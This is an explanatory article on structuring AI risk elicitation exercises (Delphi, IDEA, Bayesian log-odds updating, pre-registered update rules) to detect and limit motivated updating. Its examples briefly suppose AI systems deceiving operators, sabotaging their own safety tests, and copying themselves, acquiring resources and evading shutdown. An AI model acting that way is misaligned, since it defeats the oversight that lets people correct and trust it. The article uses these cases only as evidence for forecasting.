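# Designing AI risk estimation exercises that limit motivated updating

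## How AI risk estimates are obtained from experts

AI risk estimation means putting numbers on harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, from fraud and cyberattacks to human extinction. The gravest harms have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so governments, companies and researchers turn to the judgement of specialists and experienced forecasters. They usually gather it through structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from a group of people and combining them.

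In many exercises, organisers ask the same people whether their estimates have changed as new evidence arrives. Motivated updating occurs when someone responds more readily to welcome evidence than to equally strong unwelcome evidence, as a person might who hopes that AI is safe or who has built a career on the view that it is dangerous. Organisers can try to limit this by asking forecasters to state in advance how much a given result should change their estimates, by getting opponents to agree on what would test their dispute, and by scoring forecasts against outcomes.

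### What the experts are asked

A usable question specifies an event, a date and the quantity to estimate, usually a probability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts such questions in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts distributed probability across five levels of severity for the following five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming that organisations and governments continued their existing practices.

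Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier exercise, estimated a roughly 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. This is about one-seventh of the estimate for a $100 billion loss, but the two figures are consistent because such a loss is far less extreme than extinction. They would appear to conflict if quoted without their definitions.

In other exercises, experts estimate the date by which an event will reach a fixed probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and staff checked, counts this 69-year gap as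 a framing effect. It also notes that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the two events.

The format of an exercise determines whether researchers can study how experts change their minds. A one-off survey reaches many people cheaply, but differences between surveys may partly reflect who replied. This could explain part of the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the median predicted date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier. A repeated panel questions a standing group several times. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025.

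Tournaments and forecasting platforms ask participants for probabilities on questions with fixed resolution criteria. They score the forecasts once the answer is known, ideally with a rule that gives honest reporting the best expected score. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues point out that the question's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. In risk modeling, researchers instead break a harmful event into steps and ask experts for a number at each one.

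### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Much structured elicitation descends from the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Its core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. An organiser sends every panellist the same question and definitions. Each panellist answers alone and writes down a reason. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the panellists may revise their answers.

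Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of this kind. Anonymity makes it harder for a junior researcher to defer to a famous one, and the written reasons show when two people disagree only because they interpret a term differently. But Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages describe what the panel believes and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

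1. **Investigate.** The experts study the material and each makes a first estimate alone.
2. **Discuss.** They see one another's estimates and talk them through, usually with a moderator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second estimate, which may or may not differ from the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of the discussion as resolving ambiguous language, sharing evidence and promoting critical thinking, not reaching consensus. Any remaining disagreement among the experts goes into the final calculation as it stands.

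### From a benchmark score to a probability

That study is a small pilot, and its published raw data show how the protocol affects people's estimates. It concerned one step in a cyberattack, in which a criminal group already inside a large company's systems has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Participants in the pilot estimated how far a language model would raise that chance.

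The organisers described the language model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, each with a recorded solving time for the fastest human team. They picked five exercises, with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success, assuming that exercise was the hardest the model could solve.

The organisers invited twenty people from think tanks, academia, research labs and government. Eleven accepted and nine took part, two of whom left after the first hour. The workshop ran online for two hours in two separate groups, with fifteen minutes for each exercise. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read, estimate and write a short rationale, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The organisers later dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

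Murray and colleagues pooled the remaining answers and found that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. Those models have long been superseded. A model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise the chance to between 40% and 65%. This second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. Their disagreement began to appear in the estimates for the fourth exercise, which took the fastest human team 244 minutes.

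| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from about 18 percentage points to about 25. Both groups had the same materials and procedure. Group A had reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that such exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development is messy. The average of the five final answers is 48%, a figure none of the experts gave.

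Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the example does show that agreement after discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, since the same person might have reached a different estimate with different colleagues. Readers also can't tell from the numbers why someone changed their estimate. In the first exercise, one expert went from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion, and the published table gives no rationale for either figure. The expert may have realized they had misread the question, or may have given way to the others.

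### A complete risk model

The pilot covered one step of one attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend the approach to whole scenarios in six stages. They choose the scenarios, break each one into parameters and estimate the risk without AI. They then select indicators of AI capability, usually benchmarks, ask experts how each level of capability would change the parameters, and combine the answers. For a cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is

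number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

In an invented example, ten groups each make twenty attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. Because these four factors are multiplied, an expert's bias compounds, and one who sets each factor 50% too high gets a total about five times too high.

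The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, because the attacker has to complete several steps. If three steps have chances of success of 50%, 40% and 50%, assuming any earlier steps succeeded, the whole attack succeeds 10% of the time.

An expert gives four numbers for each parameter at each of about five levels of AI capability: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those bounds. Asking for the bounds and the confidence separately guards against overconfidence. The organisers also supply historical base rates, run simple calibration exercises, and bring in superforecasters (generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments) to probe the experts' reasoning. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

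To combine the answers, the organisers turn the four numbers each expert gives for a parameter into a probability curve. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many times. Drawing from one expert at a time keeps each person's assumptions together, and the spread of totals preserves the disagreement between experts.

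To check the stage that estimates risk without AI, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer. It also tested only whether an expert notices bad numbers in a familiar field, which is easier than judging what a future AI system would change.

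In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts provide estimates for one scenario over two rounds. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The spread also widened as the benchmark exercises got harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable systems. The study covers nine scenarios in all and uses language models as simulated experts to supply estimates at scale. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this time.

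### How much should evidence move an estimate?

A discussion or a new test result gives a forecaster a reason to revise. Bayes' rule fixes how large the revision should be, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a laboratory is about to test whether AI systems deceive their operators. The forecaster thinks a positive result is 60% likely if the catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 60/20, or 3.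 Multiplying the forecaster's original odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 40/80, or one half, and would lower the probability from 10% to about 5%.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of 10% are about −2.20, and adding the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, gives −1.10, the log odds of 25%. A second, independent result of the same strength adds another 1.10 and brings the log odds to zero, which is 50%. The two results are equally strong, but the first raises the forecaster's estimate by 15 percentage points and the second by 25. For someone who starts at 1%, the same result raises the estimate by only about two points. Because equally strong evidence always shifts log odds by the same amount, they are the better scale for comparing revisions by people who start from different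 places, or for comparing a move up with a move down.

Adding log odds in this way requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, and in AI they often are not. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities tend to be correlated, so two impressive benchmark scores may provide little more evidence than one.

Forecasters who use Bayes' rule must also judge the likelihood ratio themselves. A colleague who starts from the same 10% but gives the positive result a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move only to about 12%, so the two can reach different estimates without either making an arithmetic error.

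### Why AI risk is a hard case

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, explain that models of catastrophic AI risk cannot be checked against past events the way insurers can check flood models against decades of records. The catastrophes have not occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent them. An exercise's ultimate question, the long-run question it is about, may concern the year 2100, too late for anyone to use the answer to correct a forecaster, so experts have no track record on it. Good results on short-range questions are somewhat reassuring, but Sarma and colleagues caution that they do not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

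Forecasters currently have to rely on indirect evidence, and they disagree about what it means. The question in the Cybench pilot stipulated what a model could solve, but the two groups disagreed about what that would imply for real attacks. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more exercises of the same kind would not help, and called for tests closer to the real harm, such as trials that compare people's performance with and without AI assistance. Until such tests exist, a forecaster has wide freedom to call a result alarming or trivial.

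Many of those forecasters also have a stake in the answer. An employee of an AI company may own its shares, a safety researcher's funding may depend on the danger being real, and anyone who has published a confident prediction has a reputation to protect. Sarma and colleagues warn that prediction market participants with stakes in AI companies may have reasons to distort prices. Excluding such people would make it harder to find qualified forecasters, since few experts know both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

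Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that anonymous answers and aggregate reporting limit the effect. Anonymity means panellists don't have to answer in front of an audience, but what they privately hope is true can still bias their answers. Averaging cancels these biases only if they run in different directions.

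## What motivated updating is and how to tell it from other errors

Motivated updating is asymmetric updating caused by a wish. Organisers can attribute it to someone only after establishing that the person's log odds moved further for evidence in one direction than for equally strong evidence in the other, and that a wish caused the difference.

The definition applies to how forecasters revise their estimates, not to the estimates themselves. A forecaster who discounts each alarming result as it comes in is updating in a motivated way, even if their 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe looks sensible. A forecaster who reached a 1% estimate through wishful thinking is not doing so if they respond correctly to every new result.

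### The regression test

Experimenters look for the effect with a regression that Möbius, Niederle and colleagues devised for their work on self-confidence. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, uses the same equation, which in words is:

new log odds = d × old log odds + w × welcome evidence − u × unwelcome evidence

The log odds are for the outcome the person hopes for, such as "AI does not cause a catastrophe by 2100". Each piece of evidence enters as the absolute value of its log likelihood ratio, and the researcher estimates the weights d, w and u from many revisions. All three equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If w is 2, the person treats one welcome result as if it were two. If updating is motivated, w should be larger than u.

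Even a moderate gap between the two weights compounds over repeated updates. Suppose a forecaster hopes that AI is safe, gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and gives welcome results full weight (w = 1) but unwelcome results half weight (u = 0.5). An alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the estimate to 25%, but this forecaster raises it only to 16%. A reassuring result of equal strength would return the correct estimate to 10%, but it lowers this forecaster's estimate to 6%. After five such pairs of results, which should cancel out, the forecaster's estimate is below 1%.

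Researchers can't tell what causes a gap between w and u from the gap alone. They also need a neutral comparison, in which people receive the same evidence but have no reason to prefer either answer. If wishes cause the gap, w should be higher than the weight people give the evidence in the neutral comparison, and u should be lower.

The regression also requires a known likelihood ratio. Barron could supply one because his participants judged which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One urn held five blue balls and three red, the other three blue and five red, so a blue ball favoured the first urn by exactly 5 to 3. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio this way for a laboratory test for AI deception, so a lopsided revision could have several other explanations.

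### Errors that look the same

The table applies the regression to four invented forecasters. Each receives either an alarming result, with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe, or a reassuring result of the same strength. The figures are their new estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

| Forecaster | From 10%, alarming result | From 10%, reassuring result | From 90%, alarming result | From 90%, reassuring result |
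|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 25% | 4% | 96% | 75% |
| Hopes for safety (u = 0.5) | 16% | 4% | 94% | 75% |
| Updates too little (w and u = 0.5) | 16% | 6% | 94% | 84% |
| Favours existing view (d = 1.2) | 18% | 2% | 98% | 82% |

Psychologists use the term **conservatism** for updating too little in both directions. A conservative forecaster who starts at 10% responds to the alarming result as the hopeful one does, by moving to 16%. An organiser who saw only that revision might accuse the forecaster of resisting bad news. The two differ in how they respond to the reassuring result, which the hopeful forecaster accepts in full and the conservative one again accepts only in part. If all the news during a panel points in one direction, the organiser may never be able to make this comparison.

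**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what a person already believes, whether or not they like it. In the regression it appears as a d above 1, which pushes the old estimate further from 50% at each revision. Among people who think catastrophe unlikely and hope they are right, confirmation bias and motivated updating produce similar numbers. They produce different numbers for a safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and hopes to be wrong. Motivated updating would make this researcher quick to accept the reassuring result and lower the estimate to 75%, while confirmation bias would leave it at 82%. People whose hopes and expectations conflict are therefore especially useful to an organiser trying to tell the two errors apart.

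**Honest disagreement about what evidence shows.** A person who considers a test uninformative should update little on its result, provided they would also update little on the opposite result. An organiser who assumed a single likelihood ratio for both groups in the Cybench pilot would miss this and conclude that the group with doubts about the hacking exercises was ignoring the evidence.

Even that check has to allow for tests that are more informative in one direction. Suppose researchers would find a model sabotaging its own safety tests 10% of the time if a catastrophe were coming, and 1% of the time if not. Finding sabotage has a likelihood ratio of 10 and should raise an estimate from 10% to 53%. Not finding it has a ratio of 90/99 and should lower the estimate only to about 9%. Both revisions are correct, although one is much larger. To judge them, an organiser needs to know what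 ratio the forecaster gave to each outcome before learning which one occurred.

**Distrust of a source** can make a forecaster respond far more to bad news than to good news, even if the forecaster is not hoping for either. Suppose an AI company announces that its model has passed a safety test that safe models pass 80% of the time and dangerous models 40% of the time. If the company is sure to report the result honestly, the announcement favours safety by 2 to 1. But if the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the company would have announced a pass whatever the result, the announcement has a 90% chance of appearing if the model is safe and a 70% chance if it is dangerous, so it favours safety by only about 1.3 to 1. An admitted failure would still favour danger by the full 3 to 1, because the company had no reason to invent one.

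Distrust of a source is harder to classify than the other errors that resemble motivated updating, because it can itself be motivated, as when someone finds fault with a source only after hearing an unwelcome result. Before a laboratory's results come out, an organiser can ask each participant how reliable they consider it, then compare that answer with what they say afterwards.

**People may report an estimate that differs from what they believe.** An employee of an AI company might become much more worried after an alarming result but still report the old estimate because a manager could see it. The regression would then show a small u even though the employee's beliefs had moved as they should. Anonymous answers reduce this problem, but payments can reintroduce it. Barron's participants earned money for accuracy, and in two of his three groups they also received £10 if one particular urn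 was the true one and £0.10 if it was not. A cautious participant can hedge by understating the chance of the £10 urn, which earns them more for accuracy if they don't get the £10.

Some participants apparently shaded their answers. Two groups had identical incentives, but one saw a payment table that combined the two sums, while the other saw only the accuracy payment. Their reported beliefs differed significantly, with more low reports in the group whose table made the opportunity easy to see. Barron then asked everyone about events with known probabilities, estimated how far each person shaded their answers, and corrected for it. A panellist who owns shares in an AI company and also earns money for accurate forecasts may have a similar reason to shade an answer, but organisers can't look up the true probability of an AI catastrophe to make the same correction.

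### Experiments that found a preference for good news

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective feedback about their own intelligence and beauty. Participants updated their beliefs fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news. After bad news, they largely ignored how strong the signal was, updated much less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the signal made no difference. The effect may be narrower than the title implies, since Barron, in a review of the literature, reports that the study found an asymmetry for beauty but not for intelligence.

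In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues studied how people revise their beliefs about their own abilities. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants estimated how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test and received imperfect signals about the answer. They gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative, and updated too little overall. Both errors shrank when some of the same participants later did the task on behalf of a robot. The definition calls for this kind of comparison, in which the evidence is similar but the participants' self-image is no longer at stake.

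*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) describes a 2011 study in which Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people about misfortunes that might happen to them, such as developing Alzheimer's disease or being robbed. Participants estimated their own risk, learned how common the event was, and then estimated again, a procedure psychologists call the belief update task. Participants revised their estimates more when the event was less common than they had feared. The researchers did not pay for accuracy, and because a participant's true risk of a future illness is unknown, they had no exact Bayesian answer to compare with each revision.

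### Experiments that did not

Coutts doubted that a single neutral comparison was enough, so he ran a larger set. He asked 326 undergraduates at New York University to judge the probability of four events. Two depended on rolls of virtual dice, one on historical temperatures, and one on performance in a quiz of mathematical and verbal skill. Some participants, chosen at random, stood to win an extra $80 if a given event had occurred. Each participant stated a probability, then received three signals about whether the event had occurred, and stated a new probability after every signal. Each signal was correct two-thirds of the time.

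Participants gave more weight to signals that an event had not occurred than to signals that it had. They did this for the quiz, where the signal was bad news about themselves, and to much the same degree for dice in which they had no stake. Neither the $80 prize nor the involvement of self-image made a detectable difference. Coutts notes that someone who compared only participants' own quiz results with another person's, without the dice, could have concluded that self-image was distorting participants' judgement. He attributes part of the asymmetry to the order of the signals, since people who had received mostly negative signals gave more weight to the next negative one.

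Barron used urns to test whether money alone produces the bias. His 222 participants, in London and Berlin, worked through five rounds. In each round they learned the starting probability of each urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six, then saw five balls and gave a new probability after each. The estimated weights on welcome and unwelcome balls were both close to 1 and did not differ significantly. As a simpler check, Barron compared people who had identical information but different amounts of money at stake, and people for whom equivalent information was good news in one round and bad news in another. None of these 45 comparisons was significant at the 5% level.

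An average like this could hide equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, so Barron also estimated the weights for each person. For most people, the difference between w and u was close to zero. His main analysis leaves out the 18% of participants who often revised in the wrong direction, for example by becoming less confident that a blue ball came from the bluer urn, but he reports the same main results with everyone included. The small prize is the larger limitation. Coutts raised it to $80 and found no effect, but an employee's shares in an AI company can be worth many thousands of times as much.

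In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2024) tested whether people trust news more simply because it makes the world seem better, with neither money nor self-image at stake. His design also avoids the problem of unknown likelihood ratios. Participants first guessed the answer to a factual question, such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years, choosing a number they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message stating that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it.

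The participant had just called "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so neither message gave any clue to which source had sent it. A person following Bayes' rule would trust both messages equally, whatever they knew about leukaemia, so any systematic preference for one message must have another cause.

In 5,692 judgements, 1,521 people rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7 points. This is a precise null result. The method could detect bias, because the same people rated news that favoured their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true. They also rated news that they had done better than expected on the experiment's own questions 8.5 points more likely to be true, though this figure is less certain (standard error 2.7 points).

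Thaler argues that people distort evidence when a belief is useful to them, for instance in maintaining their self-image or persuading others, and not merely because it is pleasant. He asked two separate groups how they expected other people to respond to news about the world. In one group, 69% thought that good news would make people happier. In the other, 36% expected people to lean towards believing good news and 30% towards believing bad news, a difference that was not statistically significant.

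The wider literature is just as divided. Barron counts three economics papers that found stronger responses to good news, three that found stronger responses to bad news, and five, including his own, that found no asymmetry due to preferences. He looked for a feature of the experiments that would explain the split but found none. Experiments about money alone generally show no preference for good news, while those about personal qualities have conflicting results. Results are also mixed in studies where participants had to form their own starting estimates, which leaves open whether wishes affect updating more when evidence is vague. If so, it would matter a great deal for AI risk.

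### Does the belief update task create the effect?

Psychologists report a preference for good news much more consistently than economists do. Much of their evidence comes from the belief update task, and critics argue that the task itself produces the result. Barron cites Shah and colleagues (2016) as a prominent example. One of their objections is that experimenters misclassify the news.

Suppose a careful shopper puts her own risk of card fraud at 10% and the average person's at 20%. The experimenter tells her that the average is 15%, and records this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate for herself. But it is lower than the average she had assumed, so she has no reason to raise her own estimate. If she doesn't raise it, she appears to be ignoring bad news. If many participants consider themselves safer than average, such errors could make the group look optimistic even if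 nobody in it is. Defenders of the task reply that the effect persists in studies that account for people's beliefs about the average.

A direct test is to run the task with events that people neither want nor fear. If the asymmetry still appears, wishes cannot be the cause. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported asymmetric updating for neutral events. Garrett and Sharot (2021), in *Failure to Replicate Burton, Harris, Shah & Hahn (2021)*, replied that three of Burton and colleagues' four experiments did not reproduce the finding, and that the pooled data from all 500 participants did not support it. They also collected new data using the original task with neutral events and found no asymmetry. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2023 as *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*.

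Garrett and Sharot currently have the stronger argument about neutral events, but showing that the task is unbiased for those events doesn't answer the objection about misclassified news for unpleasant ones. Both teams have a stake in the dispute. Sharot helped to create the task, and three of the four people who wrote the neutral-events study also wrote the 2016 critique. Even if this task proves sound, unequal responses can still arise without any wish behind them, since Coutts found an asymmetry about dice with a quite different method.

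### What AI experts might want to hear

None of these experiments tested AI experts or asked about AI. The participants were mainly students and other volunteers at university laboratories, or people doing paid tasks online. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on whether AI experts update in a motivated way. An organiser has to argue by analogy, and the analogies support different conclusions. Like Barron's participants, an expert judging AI risk has money at stake, but money had no effect in that experiment. The expert may also resemble someone judging news about their own performance or their political party, since a researcher who has argued for ten years that AI is dangerous, or that it is not, often belongs to a community that shares the view. Thaler found clear effects for both kinds of news.

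The analogy with politics also suggests that not everyone would welcome evidence that AI is safe. Some of Thaler's questions separated what is good for the world from what is good for a party. A high murder rate under President Obama was bad news for everyone, but it suited Republicans who wanted to show that his policies had failed. On questions where both considerations applied, participants leaned about five points towards the news that suited their party and showed no detectable leaning towards news that was good for the world.

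Climate change is a closer parallel. Wright's *The Good and Bad News About Beliefs* describes a study by Sunstein and colleagues of how people revise their estimates of future warming. People who doubted that humans are changing the climate revised more when they heard that temperatures would rise less than scientists had thought. Strong believers revised more when they heard that temperatures would rise further. Presumably few of the believers wanted a hotter planet, but they may have welcomed being right, or they may have shown confirmation bias. Thaler reads the study as evidence that prior beliefs drove the difference. The results alone cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody had separated what the participants hoped from what they expected.

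The same ambiguity would arise if a laboratory showed that a leading AI model deceives its operators. An employee of the developer might dread the result because it could bring regulation, while a colleague who runs the company's safety team might see it as an argument for a larger budget. An independent safety researcher may hope for a safe future and still feel vindicated. A public sceptic who has dismissed AI risk as hype would find the result embarrassing, but one who complains that companies release unreliable products could gladly cite it.

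An organiser who assumes that all these people hope for the same result can miss the bias completely. Suppose half the panellists give reassuring evidence full weight (1) and alarming evidence too little (0.5), and the other half do the reverse. If the organiser assumes that everyone hopes AI is safe and averages the weights across the panel, both kinds of evidence get 0.75. The panel then appears to underreact slightly and equally to both kinds, even though every panellist is biased.

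Organisers therefore need to ask participants privately, before each result is known, which outcome they would welcome, and record the answers. Thaler's findings suggest that the outcome that would make someone happier may not be the one that distorts their judgement, so participants should say separately which outcome they would prefer for the world and which would support their published views, their employer or their funding. They should also say which outcome they expect, so that organisers can distinguish preferences from prior beliefs. Participants with no preference are also useful as a neutral comparison.

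The timing matters because a person who has seen the result may remember having wanted it, or decide that it was never very important. Even answers given in advance will be imperfect, since people may not recognise their motives or may not want to admit them. Organisers can supplement the answers with facts that don't depend on self-knowledge, such as a participant's employer, shareholdings and published predictions.

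## Stating in advance how evidence will change an estimate

Forecasters can also commit to a pre-registered update rule by recording, before anyone has the evidence, how each possible result will change their estimates. The organiser then has a stated strength for each piece of evidence to compare with the revision that follows, much as Barron did with his urns.

Most rules concern a crux, a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate on the ultimate question. The forecaster records the probability that the crux event happens and two conditional forecasts, which are the estimates on the ultimate question if the event happens and if it doesn't. The change from today's estimate to either conditional forecast is the committed update for that outcome.

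### How the numbers fit together

A forecaster can't choose these numbers freely. Every future in which AI causes a catastrophe is one in which the crux event either happened or did not, so

today's estimate = P(crux) × estimate if it happens + P(no crux) × estimate if it does not

where P stands for probability. Numbers that satisfy the equation are coherent.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. A forecaster gives a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The forecaster also gives a crux event a 20% chance, and would change the catastrophe estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it did not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 ×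 29.7% = 25%, which matches the current estimate, as it should.

Dividing the new odds by the old odds gives the likelihood ratios. The odds are 0.333 for 25%, 0.066 for 6.2%, and 0.422 for 29.7%. The ratio is therefore about 0.20 if the event happens, which is evidence of 5 to 1 against catastrophe, and about 1.27 if it does not, which is evidence of only 1.27 to 1 in favour. The forecaster already expected the event not to happen, so this imbalance isn't a sign of bias.

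The same numbers imply that the crux event would happen in about 5% of the futures that end in catastrophe and about 25% of those that don't. A forecaster who finds those percentages implausible should change the rule.

People sometimes give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the chance of a crux event at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe if that event happens at 30%. The last two numbers imply at least a 15% chance of catastrophe, which contradicts the 10% estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded thirteen incoherent answers, 2% of the total. The survey in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) checked each forecaster's answers for this error and prompted a revision if it found one.

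The check has to be run on each participant's answers separately, because a group's median answers can fail it even if every member is coherent. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the participants concerned about AI gave a median 40% chance that evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Their median estimates of catastrophe were 20% if evaluators found this and 12% if they did not. Weighted by the 40% chance, these average to about 15%, but the group's median estimate of catastrophe was 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end.

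### Forecasters who expect to be persuaded later

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argues from the same equation that people who expect future AI systems to alarm them should already be worried. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, a hypothetical model at the time, will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate of catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

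Before seeing a scary smart GPT-6, someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If asked to consider the two cases separately, they might say 20% if GPT-6 turns out scary smart and 10% if it doesn't, which average to 18% if they think the first case is 80% likely. But they don't foresee how strongly they will react, and when a scary smart model arrives, they jump to 50%. Carlsmith points out that someone else could profit from this. The person would agree in advance to sell, for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expect the ticket to be worth only $20 to them in that case. When the time comes, it is worth $50 to them.

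Carlsmith found a similar error in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that once such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He expected to be much more afraid than that, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

A forecaster may still be able to predict the direction of a revision. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, whose risk of death is therefore 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passenger has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising the estimated risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one and lowering it to zero. The estimate will probably rise, even though the average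 change is zero. A sceptic who thinks that advanced AI is probably coming, and probably safe, can likewise expect to become somewhat more worried before becoming less so.

A coherent forecaster should never give more than a 1 in x chance that their risk estimate will become x times as large. Otherwise, those increases alone would push the average of their possible future estimates above today's estimate. Someone at 1% should therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance that they will ever fall to 99%, since that would make their estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe 100 times as large.

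Organisers can question a dismissive estimate by checking whether it fits with how the participant expects to update. Suppose a participant puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If they give such a paper a 10% chance of appearing, and would then raise their estimate above 1%, that possibility alone contributes more than 0.1% (10% of 1%) to their current estimate. The numbers are inconsistent, but organisers can't tell from the arithmetic which of them is wrong.

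The argument also assumes that the later opinion will be the better one. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then, but he warns against treating future alarm as insight and future calm as bias. Forecasters who expect to disregard one of their own reactions should record this before seeing the result, and should apply the same standard to reassuring reactions as to alarming ones.

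### Measuring what a crux would teach

Writing rules takes time, so organisers need to pick questions that matter. Value of information measures how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change one person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues base it on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a new estimate is right, the expected improvement from using it instead of the old one is

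gain(new, old) = new × log(new/old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new)/(1 − old))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average gain across the two answers:

VOI = P(crux) × gain(estimate if it happens, today's estimate) + P(no crux) × gain(estimate if it does not, today's estimate)

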